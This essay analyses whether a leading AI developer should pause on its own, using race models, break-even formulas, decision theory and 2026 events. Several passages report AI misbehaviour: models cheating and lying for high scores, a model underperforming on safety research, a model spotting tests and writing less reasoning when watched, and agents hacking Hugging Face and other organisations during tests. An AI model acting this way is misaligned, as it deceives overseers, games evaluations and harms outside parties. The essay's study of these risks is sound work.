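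Vitalik uses an old essay of Alexander's to argue against him. The essay distinguished methods that favour whoever is right, such as logical debate, from methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Vitalik thinks Plan C abandons the ideal of using the first kind, because a head start is as useful to a company that is wrong about its own virtue as to one that is right.

Despite this objection, one of the five developers may really be the safest, and the world loses something if it stops because the other four also claim to be. The objection does show that a developer needs evidence that would convince somebody outside the company, such as reports from evaluators with full access, or a record of keeping expensive promises. GovAI notes that Anthropic mostly sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress, and has to get outside review of its reports only under narrow conditions.

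### Can a lead buy safety?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the same basic reason for wanting a lead and for wanting a pause. Making each generation of systems safe takes time, and a developer that moves on too early may not get another chance. He hopes AI systems will do much of the alignment research, since human researchers are few and slow, but thinks the time available will still matter.

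How much a few months can improve safety is very uncertain. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the methods companies use to train their models and now a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three lectures on the risk of AI takeover. He argued in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) that today's training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. None of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. The hope that AI will do the safety research also has problems. In *AI #194*, Zvi notes a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

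Decker gives one of the strongest reasons to doubt Alexander's plan. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes, he says that a period of "researching alignment" isn't meaningful. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where there is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash and engineers patch one fault after another. Nobody could have made jet airliners safe by thinking about them before they existed. If he's right, a leading developer that pauses for six months with its most advanced system may find little to do except fix the faults it already knows about.

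Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him for his mistakes until he learns not to make any. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength, and Alexander invites the reader to ask whether Decker's good behaviour would last. This is a fair reply to the idea that patching will be enough, because a fault may not appear until the system is too powerful to correct. But the story doesn't show that a few months of research would find the fault. It may even suggest the opposite, since the demons could study their obedient slave for a long time without learning what he planned.

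The results of one economic model are more hopeful. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the lab moves some of the customers' share to safety research early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point. So, in the model, a developer can get most of the benefit by serving fewer customers, without falling behind. But Gan assumes that safety research reduces the danger, so the model isn't evidence that it does. A real company that turned customers away would also have less money for its next training run.

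The developer must also have a lead to use. By public measures, one American company's lead over another is tiny. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the capabilities index of Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and trails it by three points on another index. Their unreleased models may be further apart. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that models anyone can download and run, many of them Chinese, are just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Alexander's plan can survive a tie between Anthropic and OpenAI if both join the final pause, because they can then use their joint lead over everyone else. If OpenAI would not join, Anthropic has almost no lead for a lone pause to waste.

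### Will the leader stop when it matters?

A lead is useful for safety only if the company gives some of it up. The record of companies doing this is short and mixed. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts how OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test further. Safety testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's own rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

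So OpenAI did accept a short delay, but then released a model whose safety was in doubt. Alexander's plan would require companies to do much better than this when their systems were worth the most. It also makes the deadline depend on rivals' progress, because a company that releases its system just before the others catch up must do so whether or not the safety work has succeeded. Decker thinks nobody could ever know that it had succeeded, which makes it even harder to say what would justify holding the system back longer.

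A company that won't pause today because its rivals are close will probably find them close later too. It can reply that a three-month pause would be more useful later, because its researchers would then have the dangerous system to study and better AI to help them study it. This is a good reason to delay a pause, if there will be a recognisable moment to begin it.

People disagree about when that moment will be. Decker thinks there is no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, and recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a model that now looks harmless. Christiano thinks AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed. He would probably slow down now, until developers and governments have the security and risk management they'd need to slow down sharply later. A leader that pauses today wastes its lead if Decker is right,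 but if Christiano is right, waiting for a clearer signal may mean it never gets to use that lead.

### Does the leader pull its rivals along?

The most detailed estimates of drafting, or how much followers gain by copying the leader, come from an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The article, about how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't draft.

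The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch, which compares the release dates of American and Chinese models of similar ability and finds an average gap of about seven months. The larger one relies on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past. The institute estimated that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months of this through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It based this estimate on the few published results, such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its R1 model. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to the gap that Epoch observed.

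The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The ChinaTalk article estimates that the real gap is about two months larger than Epoch's figure, because American companies often keep their best models private for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. If the real gap is nine months, and less computing power alone would put Chinese companies 13 months behind, drafting saves them only about four months. Yet the article suggests that drafting saves more than 6.5 months, because followers also buy last year's training data cheaply, steal secrets and read about proven methods. A nine-month gap is consistent with that larger saving only if Chinese companies would trail by more than 15 months without drafting. Drafting probably saves several months, perhaps half of the lead that the Americans would otherwise have, but the exact number is unreliable.

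Competitors may be getting less from distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of a leading developer's model. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But anyone who uses a model to write software can still see the code it produces and many of the actions it takes, and competitors can train on those.

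If drafting is worth this much, slowing the whole American industry would reduce its lead less than one might expect. If American companies kept training but held back every new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from each one, and the true gap might stay the same or grow. Cutting American companies' computing power would reduce the lead, but not in proportion. By the institute's figures, 16 times the computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth a little over three. If that relation holds, American developers that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead. The ChinaTalk article concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily losing its lead.

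Much of this doesn't apply to a single company. If Anthropic stopped releasing models, Chinese developers could distil OpenAI's instead and would stay about as far behind the leading Americans as before. Anthropic's nearest rivals are American companies with a great deal of computing power, and they could overtake it almost at once. None of the estimates measures how much these rivals learn from Anthropic. The arithmetic of doublings also doesn't apply to a company that stops frontier training altogether, because that cuts its computing power at the frontier to zero, not by half. Drafting would soften the effect of a lone pause only if the pausing company were so far ahead that its rivals had nobody else to copy.

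The mechanism does carry over. A leader that releases its models early lets followers learn from them, which shrinks its lead. It can reduce this effect by withholding models or guarding them better. If it claims to be racing for the sake of safety but does neither, it is giving away some of the lead that is supposed to justify the race.

Carlsmith also worries that restraint could concede ground to authoritarian governments, or let progress build up unused and then reach society all at once. But he is mostly discussing restraint by whole countries. If one American company stops and the rest continue, the United States keeps most of its lead and little progress builds up unused.

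### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed the link between a developer's lead and safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The paper is mathematical and contains no data, so it can show what follows from its assumptions but not whether real companies meet them.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's safe victory is as bad to it as a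 disaster).

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is 0.4 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can accept defeat, which is worth 0.5 × *s* to it, or overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − 0.4, which makes winning worth just under *s* − 0.4. The runner-up does better by overtaking if *s* − 0.4 is more than 0.5 × *s*, which happens when *s* is more than 0.8. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, the same leader could choose a safety level of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be 60 per cent.

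Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams, extra enmity and, more surprisingly, information about who is ahead can each raise the danger. They did not study lone pauses, but their formula makes it easy to calculate what happens if a team drops out. The table applies the formula to two invented races between three developers, with enmity at 0.5 throughout.

| Capabilities | Who drops out | Winner's lead | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
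|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.0, B 0.6, C 0.5 | Nobody | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| A 1.0, B 0.6, C 0.5 | A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A 1.0, B 0.6, C 0.5 | B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| A 1.0, B 0.9, C 0.4 | Nobody | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A 1.0, B 0.9, C 0.4 | A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |

In the first race, A is well ahead and the other two are close together. If A drops out, B and C race each other with hardly any precautions, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent. This is the strongest case for the argument that pausing does harm. But if B drops out, A no longer has to rush and the danger disappears. In the second race, A leads B only slightly, and the danger disappears if A drops out, because B no longer has to cut corners to win.

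So the model supports the argument that pausing alone makes a catastrophe more likely when the developer has a clear lead over several closely matched rivals, and counts against it when the developer is about level with a single rival. On public measures, Anthropic and OpenAI look more like the second case, provided that no third company is close behind them.

The model leaves out several things that matter. All its teams have the same values, so only a lead makes any of them act more safely. That fits Decker's argument much better than Anthropic's claim to be a more responsible developer. In the model, no team speeds up by following another, and a slower race doesn't give anyone more time to learn how to make AI safe. The outcome also depends entirely on the first team to finish, whereas in reality several companies might build dangerous systems within months of each other.

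### If the argument succeeds

If acts are judged only by their expected outcomes, a pause that would do more expected harm than continuing is wrong, not just optional. Suppose a developer has good reason to put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if it continues and 25 per cent if it pauses, and nothing else is at stake. On this view, it must continue even if its staff and owners all want to stop. Anthropic writes only that a pause "could" make the world less safe.

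The answer may be different under a moral view that prohibits endangering people without their consent. If cutting the danger from 25 to 20 per cent isn't enough to override that prohibition, the developer must pause even though the outcome will probably be worse.

The harm also depends on the kind of pause. A company that stops for three months falls behind by roughly three months, or somewhat more if AI has begun to speed up its own development, while a company that stops for good gives up its whole lead. Irving defends a limited pause, and an estimate of the harm from one must also account for the chance that rivals will join it, in which case the developer may lose little of its lead.

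Anyone who accepts the harm argument must apply it to every developer. If a careful company must continue because pausing would hand the lead to a more careless one, then a careless company in the lead ought to pause if that would let a more careful one take over. The argument can therefore give at most a few developers a duty to race, and it implies that some of the others should stop.

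## How likely must it be that others will follow?

Suppose the harm argument is right that a pause nobody joins would make a catastrophe more likely. Pausing might still reduce the danger on average, because rivals might join and a joint pause would make everyone much safer. Whether it would depends on how likely rivals are to join.

### The break-even probability

Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe if every developer continues, *A* the risk if one developer pauses and nobody follows, and *P* the risk if they all pause. Let *q* be the chance of matching, which here means that all the rivals pause because the first developer did. If the developer pauses, the expected risk is

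*q* × *P* + (1 − *q*) × *A*

Pausing lowers the risk if this is less than *R*. When *A* is greater than *R*, that happens if

*q* > (*A* − *R*) / (*A* − *P*)

The top of the fraction is the extra danger if the developer pauses and nobody follows. The bottom is how much the danger falls if others match the developer's pause.

In an invented example, *R* is 20 per cent, *A* is 23 per cent and *P* is 8 per cent. Pausing alone adds 3 percentage points of risk and others matching the pause removes 15, so the break-even probability is 3/15, or 20 per cent. The table keeps *R* and *P* the same and varies *A*.

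| Risk if nobody follows (*A*) | Calculation | Break-even chance of matching |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 6 / 18 | 33% |
| 23% | 3 / 15 | 20% |
| 20.5% | 0.5 / 12.5 | 4% |
| 20% or less | none needed | No threshold |

In the last row, pausing does no harm even if every rival ignores it, so any chance that rivals will match it is a reason to pause. How likely matching must be depends heavily on *A*. A developer that thinks its rivals will probably ignore its pause can still lower the expected risk by pausing, as long as being ignored would do little harm.

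Anthropic has made two claims about lone pauses that point to different values of *A*. In a June 2026 post reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the company warned that uncoordinated slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers kept going. It also wrote that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it would change who the front-runner is. If the new front-runner were about as careful as the old one, *A* would be close to *R*, and even a small chance of matching would be enough. Only the warning about backfiring implies a high threshold. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post, suggests a higher *q*. It describes a three-month pause that outsiders could verify and predicts "enormous pressure" on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, though it calls the scenario highly speculative. Neither source gives a probability.

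A short pause gives up less of the lead than a long one, so it can be worthwhile with a lower chance that others will follow. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Six weeks seems unlikely to raise the danger by several percentage points, so a delay like this would be worthwhile even with only a slight chance of prompting others to pause.

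A developer doesn't need to know *A* exactly to use the formula. If it thinks *A* is equally likely to be 19 or 27 per cent, it can use the average, 23 per cent, as long as its uncertainty about *A* is unrelated to whether rivals will follow. Partial matching is harder. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that every rival follows, a 20 per cent chance that only the nearest one does, and a 70 per cent chance that nobody does. If the risk is 17 per cent when only the nearest rival follows, the expected risk is 20.3 per cent, slightly worse than continuing. So a 30 per cent chance that at least one rival follows may not be enough, although a 30 per cent chance that all of them follow would be.

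The formula also treats every outcome without a catastrophe as equally good. Carlsmith gives an example in which two countries race to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the other does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If your country would win the race, the formula gives a break-even probability of 10/50, or 20 per cent again. But you might think the world would be worse if your rival shaped it. Suppose survival is worth 1 if you win, 0.5 if your rival wins, and 0.75 after a joint pause. The break-even probability then rises to 63 per cent. If survival is instead worth 0.9 when your rival wins and 0.95 after a joint pause, it is 28 per cent.

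When a company works out what would be best for the world, it can legitimately count the chance that a rival would use its power badly, since that would harm everybody, but not its own preference for winning. The difference between 28 and 63 per cent depends entirely on how bad a rival's victory would be, and companies in a race are unlikely to judge each other fairly on that.

### Comparing a pause with the other options

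Even if pausing is better than continuing, the developer may have a better option. The table compares continuing with three alternatives, using the same invented values for *R* and *P*.

| Option | Risk if nobody follows | Chance that others follow | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 20% | none | 20% |
| Open-ended pause | 23% | 30% | 18.5% |
| Conditional pledge | 20% | 15% | 18.2% |
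| Limited pause | 20.5% | 25% | 17.4% |

The chance that others will follow an open-ended pause is well above the 20 per cent needed to break even, yet this option ranks last among the three alternatives to continuing. The conditional pledge is only half as likely as the open-ended pause to bring about a joint pause, but it does no harm if it fails, because the developer keeps working until the others agree. The limited pause ranks first because it keeps most of the open-ended pause's influence on rivals and does little harm if they ignore it.

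With these numbers, an open-ended pause would need a 37.5 per cent chance that others would match it to do as well as the limited one. So a developer that must choose the option with the lowest expected risk can't defend an open-ended pause just by showing that it is better than continuing. Nor can a developer reject every pause by showing that an open-ended one would do harm, because a limited pause might still be much better than continuing. The figures for the pledge and the limited pause depend on their terms, and a badly drafted pledge might influence nobody.

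### Small chances of making a difference

A developer might believe that the chance of others matching its pause is only one in a hundred, or one in a thousand. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such small chances give anyone a reason to act, mostly using examples about shoppers, voters and drivers.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't change how many chickens suffer, but a shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1/25 chance of triggering an order that causes 25 more to suffer. The expected harm of buying a chicken is therefore the suffering of one chicken. Like Parfit, Kagan counts a small chance of a large harm as a reason not to act.

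He allows an exception for a shopper with special information. If she knows that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day, she knows the butcher will order two crates whether or not she buys a chicken. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often have information like this. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and will print more only if he sells over 18,000. A customer who knows this can be nearly certain that buying one shirt will not cause Richard to print more. The unsold stock works as a buffer, which makes the expected effect of one purchase much smaller than the average effect per purchase.

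In a 2011 reply, Julia Nefsky attacked a different part of Kagan's argument, his claim that there must be a trigger even when each act seems to make only an imperceptible difference. Kagan imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which adds a tiny amount of current. The victim says he feels no pain when all the switches are off and terrible pain when they are all on, so at least one switch must change his answer. Nefsky argued that a slight change in the cause of a harm need not make any difference to the harm that matters morally. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr argues that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion was false, because the best theories of vagueness imply that there is a threshold somewhere. But a developer also needs some idea of how close the threshold is, so Budolfson's objection is more relevant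 to AI.

Frontier AI has far fewer participants than these markets. In an interview with Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving said that one could probably list fewer than ten people who could slow AI down if they all agreed: the heads of the labs, the leaders of a couple of countries, and potentially some people in China. Unlike a butcher who loses one customer, every frontier developer would notice if another stopped. A developer considering a pause could also ask the others beforehand what they would do. So nobody has to estimate the chance that others will follow by dividing one by a very large number.

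Suppose there are five AI developers. The first is willing to pause alone, the second will pause once one company has stopped, the third once two have, the fourth once three have, and the fifth once all the others have. The first developer's pause then leads all the others to stop. But if the second developer also waits for two companies to stop, nobody follows and the pause achieves nothing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described chains like this in 1978. Because the chance that others will follow can be close to one or close to zero depending on a single company's attitude, a developer considering a pause has good reason to find out what its nearest rival would do before estimating that chance.

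If the buffer is very large, coordination among the willing may not help either. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post, argues that if everyone who might be willing to change their behaviour still couldn't get past one of Budolfson's buffers, they have no more reason to act as a group than each has to act alone. Applied to AI, this means that if a joint pause by all the willing companies would achieve nothing, one company can't be at fault for failing to start it. If the willing companies could succeed together but each holds back because it doubts the others, they are partly responsible for the small chance that each assigns to success.

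Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, raises a further problem for anyone who relies on expected effects alone. Ms Lavish drives her SUV for fun on most Sundays, often travels for weekends away and holidays, and heats an indoor pool. Ms Green lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one of Green's trips produces as much carbon as one of Lavish's, the two trips have the same expected harm. So if expected harm makes Lavish's drive wrong, it probably makes Green's wrong too, although Green has already given up so much. Similarly, the break-even formula gives the same result for a developer that has already paused twice as for one that never has, provided their next pauses would have the same effects.

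### What a pause causes and what it reveals

So far, *q* has been the chance that rivals pause because the developer did. But two companies might both pause without either influencing the other, for instance because their leaders think alike and have seen the same evidence. Decision theorists disagree about whether this should affect what the developer does.

According to causal decision theory, an agent should count only what its act would bring about. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should consider how good the outcome is likely to be, given that it performs the act, so it also counts what the act reveals. The difference matters when two developers have to decide at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The table gives invented figures for the risk of catastrophe in each case.

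| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 8% | 23% |
| **Developer continues** | 15% | 20% |

Suppose the developer puts the chance that its rival will pause at 20 per cent. Its own choice can't change what the rival is doing, so a causal decision theorist uses 20 per cent in both rows. Pausing then gives an expected risk of 20 per cent and continuing gives 19, so the developer should continue.

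But suppose the two companies are similar. If this developer pauses, that is a sign that the rival is pausing too, so the chance of the rival pausing is 40 per cent. If it continues, the chance is only 10 per cent. (These figures fit the overall 20 per cent if the developer thought beforehand that it had a one-in-three chance of pausing.) An evidential decision theorist uses 40 per cent to work out the risk of pausing and 10 per cent to work out the risk of continuing. The expected risk is 17 per cent for pausing and 19.5 per cent for continuing, so on this view the developer should pause.

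A causal theorist objects that this confuses making something happen with getting good news about it. If the rival has already decided to continue, pausing will not change that decision. The evidential theorist replies that if the agents really are alike, those who reason evidentially will tend to end up in the top left cell, where the risk is 8 per cent.

Douglas Hofstadter defended a strong form of this idea, which he called superrationality, in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He argued that if all the players in a prisoner's dilemma are perfectly rational and know that the others are too, they must all reach the same answer. Each player should therefore cooperate, because everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.

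Hofstadter tested this on twenty of his friends by asking each to make a single choice that would count against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 each, two defectors would earn $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator would earn $5 while the cooperator got nothing. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. The players were clever and had the same instructions and plenty of time to think, but they still didn't reason alike.

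Rival AI companies may be more alike than Hofstadter's friends. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, staff move between the companies, and their leaders read much of the same research and face similar pressure from investors. These are reasons to expect that what persuades one company's leaders will sometimes persuade another's. But superrationality requires the companies to make the decision in the same way, and having similar staff and methods doesn't guarantee that. Carlsmith points out that a competitor might not believe in the danger at all, and would then rush ahead whatever it expected the others to do. Even two companies that reason identically may act differently because one is ahead. For example, both might accept that only a company with a comfortable lead should pause.

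The dispute between the two theories also matters less when a developer announces its pause. Rivals then learn about it before they respond, so any influence the announcement has on them is an effect of the pause, which both theories count. Correlation matters mainly for decisions that companies make privately at about the same time, such as whether to start a large training run this month. Not every rival that might pause should count toward *q*, because some might have paused anyway, and in that case the risk from continuing is lower too.

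A developer might pause on a moral principle about how to act as one member of a group, whatever it predicts the others will do. Carlsmith mentions a company that drops out because it wants to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow, even though it doesn't expect them to. This reasoning sounds like superrationality, but the company can't claim that its choice is evidence of what the others will do.

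### Who does the estimating?

A developer has to estimate *R*, *A*, *P* and *q* itself, and it has a large financial interest in the answer. Suppose a neutral observer would put *A* at 21 per cent and the chance of matching at 15 per cent, with *R* and *P* as before. The break-even probability is then 1/13, or about 8 per cent, so pausing lowers the risk. If the company thinks slightly worse of its rivals, it might put *A* at 24 per cent and the chance of matching at 10 per cent. Its break-even probability is then 25 per cent, so it continues. Neither error is very large, and the company's leaders could make both sincerely.

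Financial pressure can affect a company's decisions even after its leaders have publicly said what would be safer. In November, Anthropic began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the gap to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. This is UNN's own explanation. Anthropic may also have wanted to start with a wait it could keep to, and Amodei says it may get longer. But the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it is reasonable to ask for an outside check on its numbers.

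People can also be biased in favor of a pause. A campaigner who has spent years calling for one may be too confident that others would follow, and an employee may enjoy the admiration a dramatic gesture would bring. The best correction is to have people with different interests estimate each quantity separately, and to ask the rivals directly whether they would follow.

The chance that others will match a pause also depends on what companies say about matching it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that the people building AI increasingly thought progress might soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework. In a stag hunt, as Carlsmith warns, the belief that nobody else will stop can be self-fulfilling,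 whereas credible signs of willingness to stop make cooperation more likely.

Rivals may also have selfish reasons to follow. *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven) argues that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as well as its enemies. If a country thinks this danger is great enough compared with the benefit of winning, it is better off stopping, even if it cares about nobody else. The essay is about states, and it leaves open whether any of them believes this. But a company's owners would also die in a catastrophe, so a developer shouldn't assume that only altruistic rivals would pause too.

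Even disinterested developers would face another problem, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes with a simple model. Several agents can each do something that will affect everyone, and each does it if its own honest estimate is that the benefits outweigh the harm. Some agents will overestimate the benefits relative to the harm and others will underestimate them, so a harmful act will go ahead if even one agent wrongly judges it beneficial. When each agent has a probability *p* of making that mistake, the probability that at least one of *N* agents will do so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five agents and a 16 per cent chance of error each, the probability that the harmful act goes ahead is 58 per cent.

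This unilateralist's curse applies more directly to continuing development than to pausing unilaterally. One developer can expose the whole world to a dangerous system even if every other developer objects, but it can't prevent the others from building one just by pausing. If five companies each ask whether their next model is safe enough to train, for example, the most optimistic company decides how much danger everyone faces.

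The model also covers plans that any one agent can spoil. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of the god Baldr, whom the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him. Everything wept except one giantess, so he stayed there. A pause that needs every frontier developer has the same weakness, because the company with the lowest opinion of the pause can ruin it by continuing. So here too the curse is a reason against continuing.

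The curse can also apply to a lone pause. If *A* is higher than *R*, pausing alone harms everyone, and among several careful companies, the one that most underestimates this harm is the most likely to pause. With the invented numbers, this mistake would add 3 points to the risk. But the curse is milder for acts that people can undo, and a limited pause is much easier to undo than the release of a dangerous system. The company could resume when it saw that nobody was following, although it might not recover its lead.

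Bostrom and colleagues propose that each agent be more reluctant to act alone than its own estimate suggests. One way to do this is to imagine a majority vote among all the agents who could act. Frontier developers would probably vote to continue, since they are the companies that have chosen to build. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that such a vote may be skewed if it leaves out people who could have developed the ability to act but didn't because they thought the act was a bad idea. They add that there may be moral grounds for giving a vote to everyone the act affects. A researcher who refused to join a frontier company would then have a say, and so would the billions of people whom a catastrophe would kill.

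The model assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that it doesn't matter who acts. But AI companies use much of the same evidence, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which weakens the curse. And according to the harm argument, it matters a great deal who builds the system. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, since dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by ignoring their peers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. The concession supports a company that wants to pause against its rivals' advice at least as much as one that wants to continue.

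One of the paper's examples involves an estimate much like *A*. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible, and at first resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was building such a bomb, so he told a colleague, which helped to start the British programme. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

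## Do others follow when one actor stops first?

One way to estimate how likely rivals are to match a pause is to look at earlier occasions when one company or country held back first. But if two companies slow down in the same month, the second may have followed the first, or both may have reacted to the same accident. A rival can also praise a pause while it continues training. So it helps to know when each rival made its decision, its stated reason and what it gave up.

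### Before 2026

Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic delayed the release of its first model by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. According to a fuller account quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic no longer saw a reason to wait. Amodei thinks the delay probably gained the world a few months. No rival showed similar restraint, but Anthropic does not seem to have announced the delay at the time, so rivals had little to follow.

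Safety policies spread much more visibly. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish such policies. Anthropic's example probably helped, but some of these companies would probably have written a policy anyway. The British government had asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023, and the evaluation group METR was recommending such policies to the whole industry.

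Anthropic's rivals also left out its most demanding clause, an unconditional pledge to pause. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and OpenAI added a similar exception two months later. Anthropic moved towards its rivals' position when it withdrew the pledge in 2026.

### An accident and two pauses

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The pause was partial. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning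 (training by reward) that prepares the latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. None of these accounts estimates the cost of the pause.

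On 31 August, Anthropic announced its own restrictions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, had stopped using the riskier environments in which its models practise tasks during training.

Anthropic made its announcement after OpenAI, but it would probably have stopped using the risky environments even if OpenAI had carried on training throughout August, because it was dealing with accidents of its own. On 30 July, as the Anadolu Agency reported, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company ought to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. A company can follow this advice and learn from a rival's accident whether or not the rival pauses.

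Other developers kept releasing new models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac, and Bloomberg reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a test model on 21 August, three days after OpenAI's announcement. But companies release models months after they start training them, so these launches are weak evidence about whether anyone had slowed down.

### A promise that OpenAI matched

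On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relayed a report that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. Amodei published his first essay on pacing the next day, so it can't have prompted OpenAI to start thinking about a slowdown. Amodei's two reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build AI and that the Hugging Face attack might recur on a larger scale, and Altman could see both for himself.

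Altman responded, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This statement did not commit OpenAI to anything, but on the same day he promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access. This is the clearest example from 2026 of one developer matching another, because Anthropic committed to a specific measure without waiting for anyone and OpenAI immediately followed.

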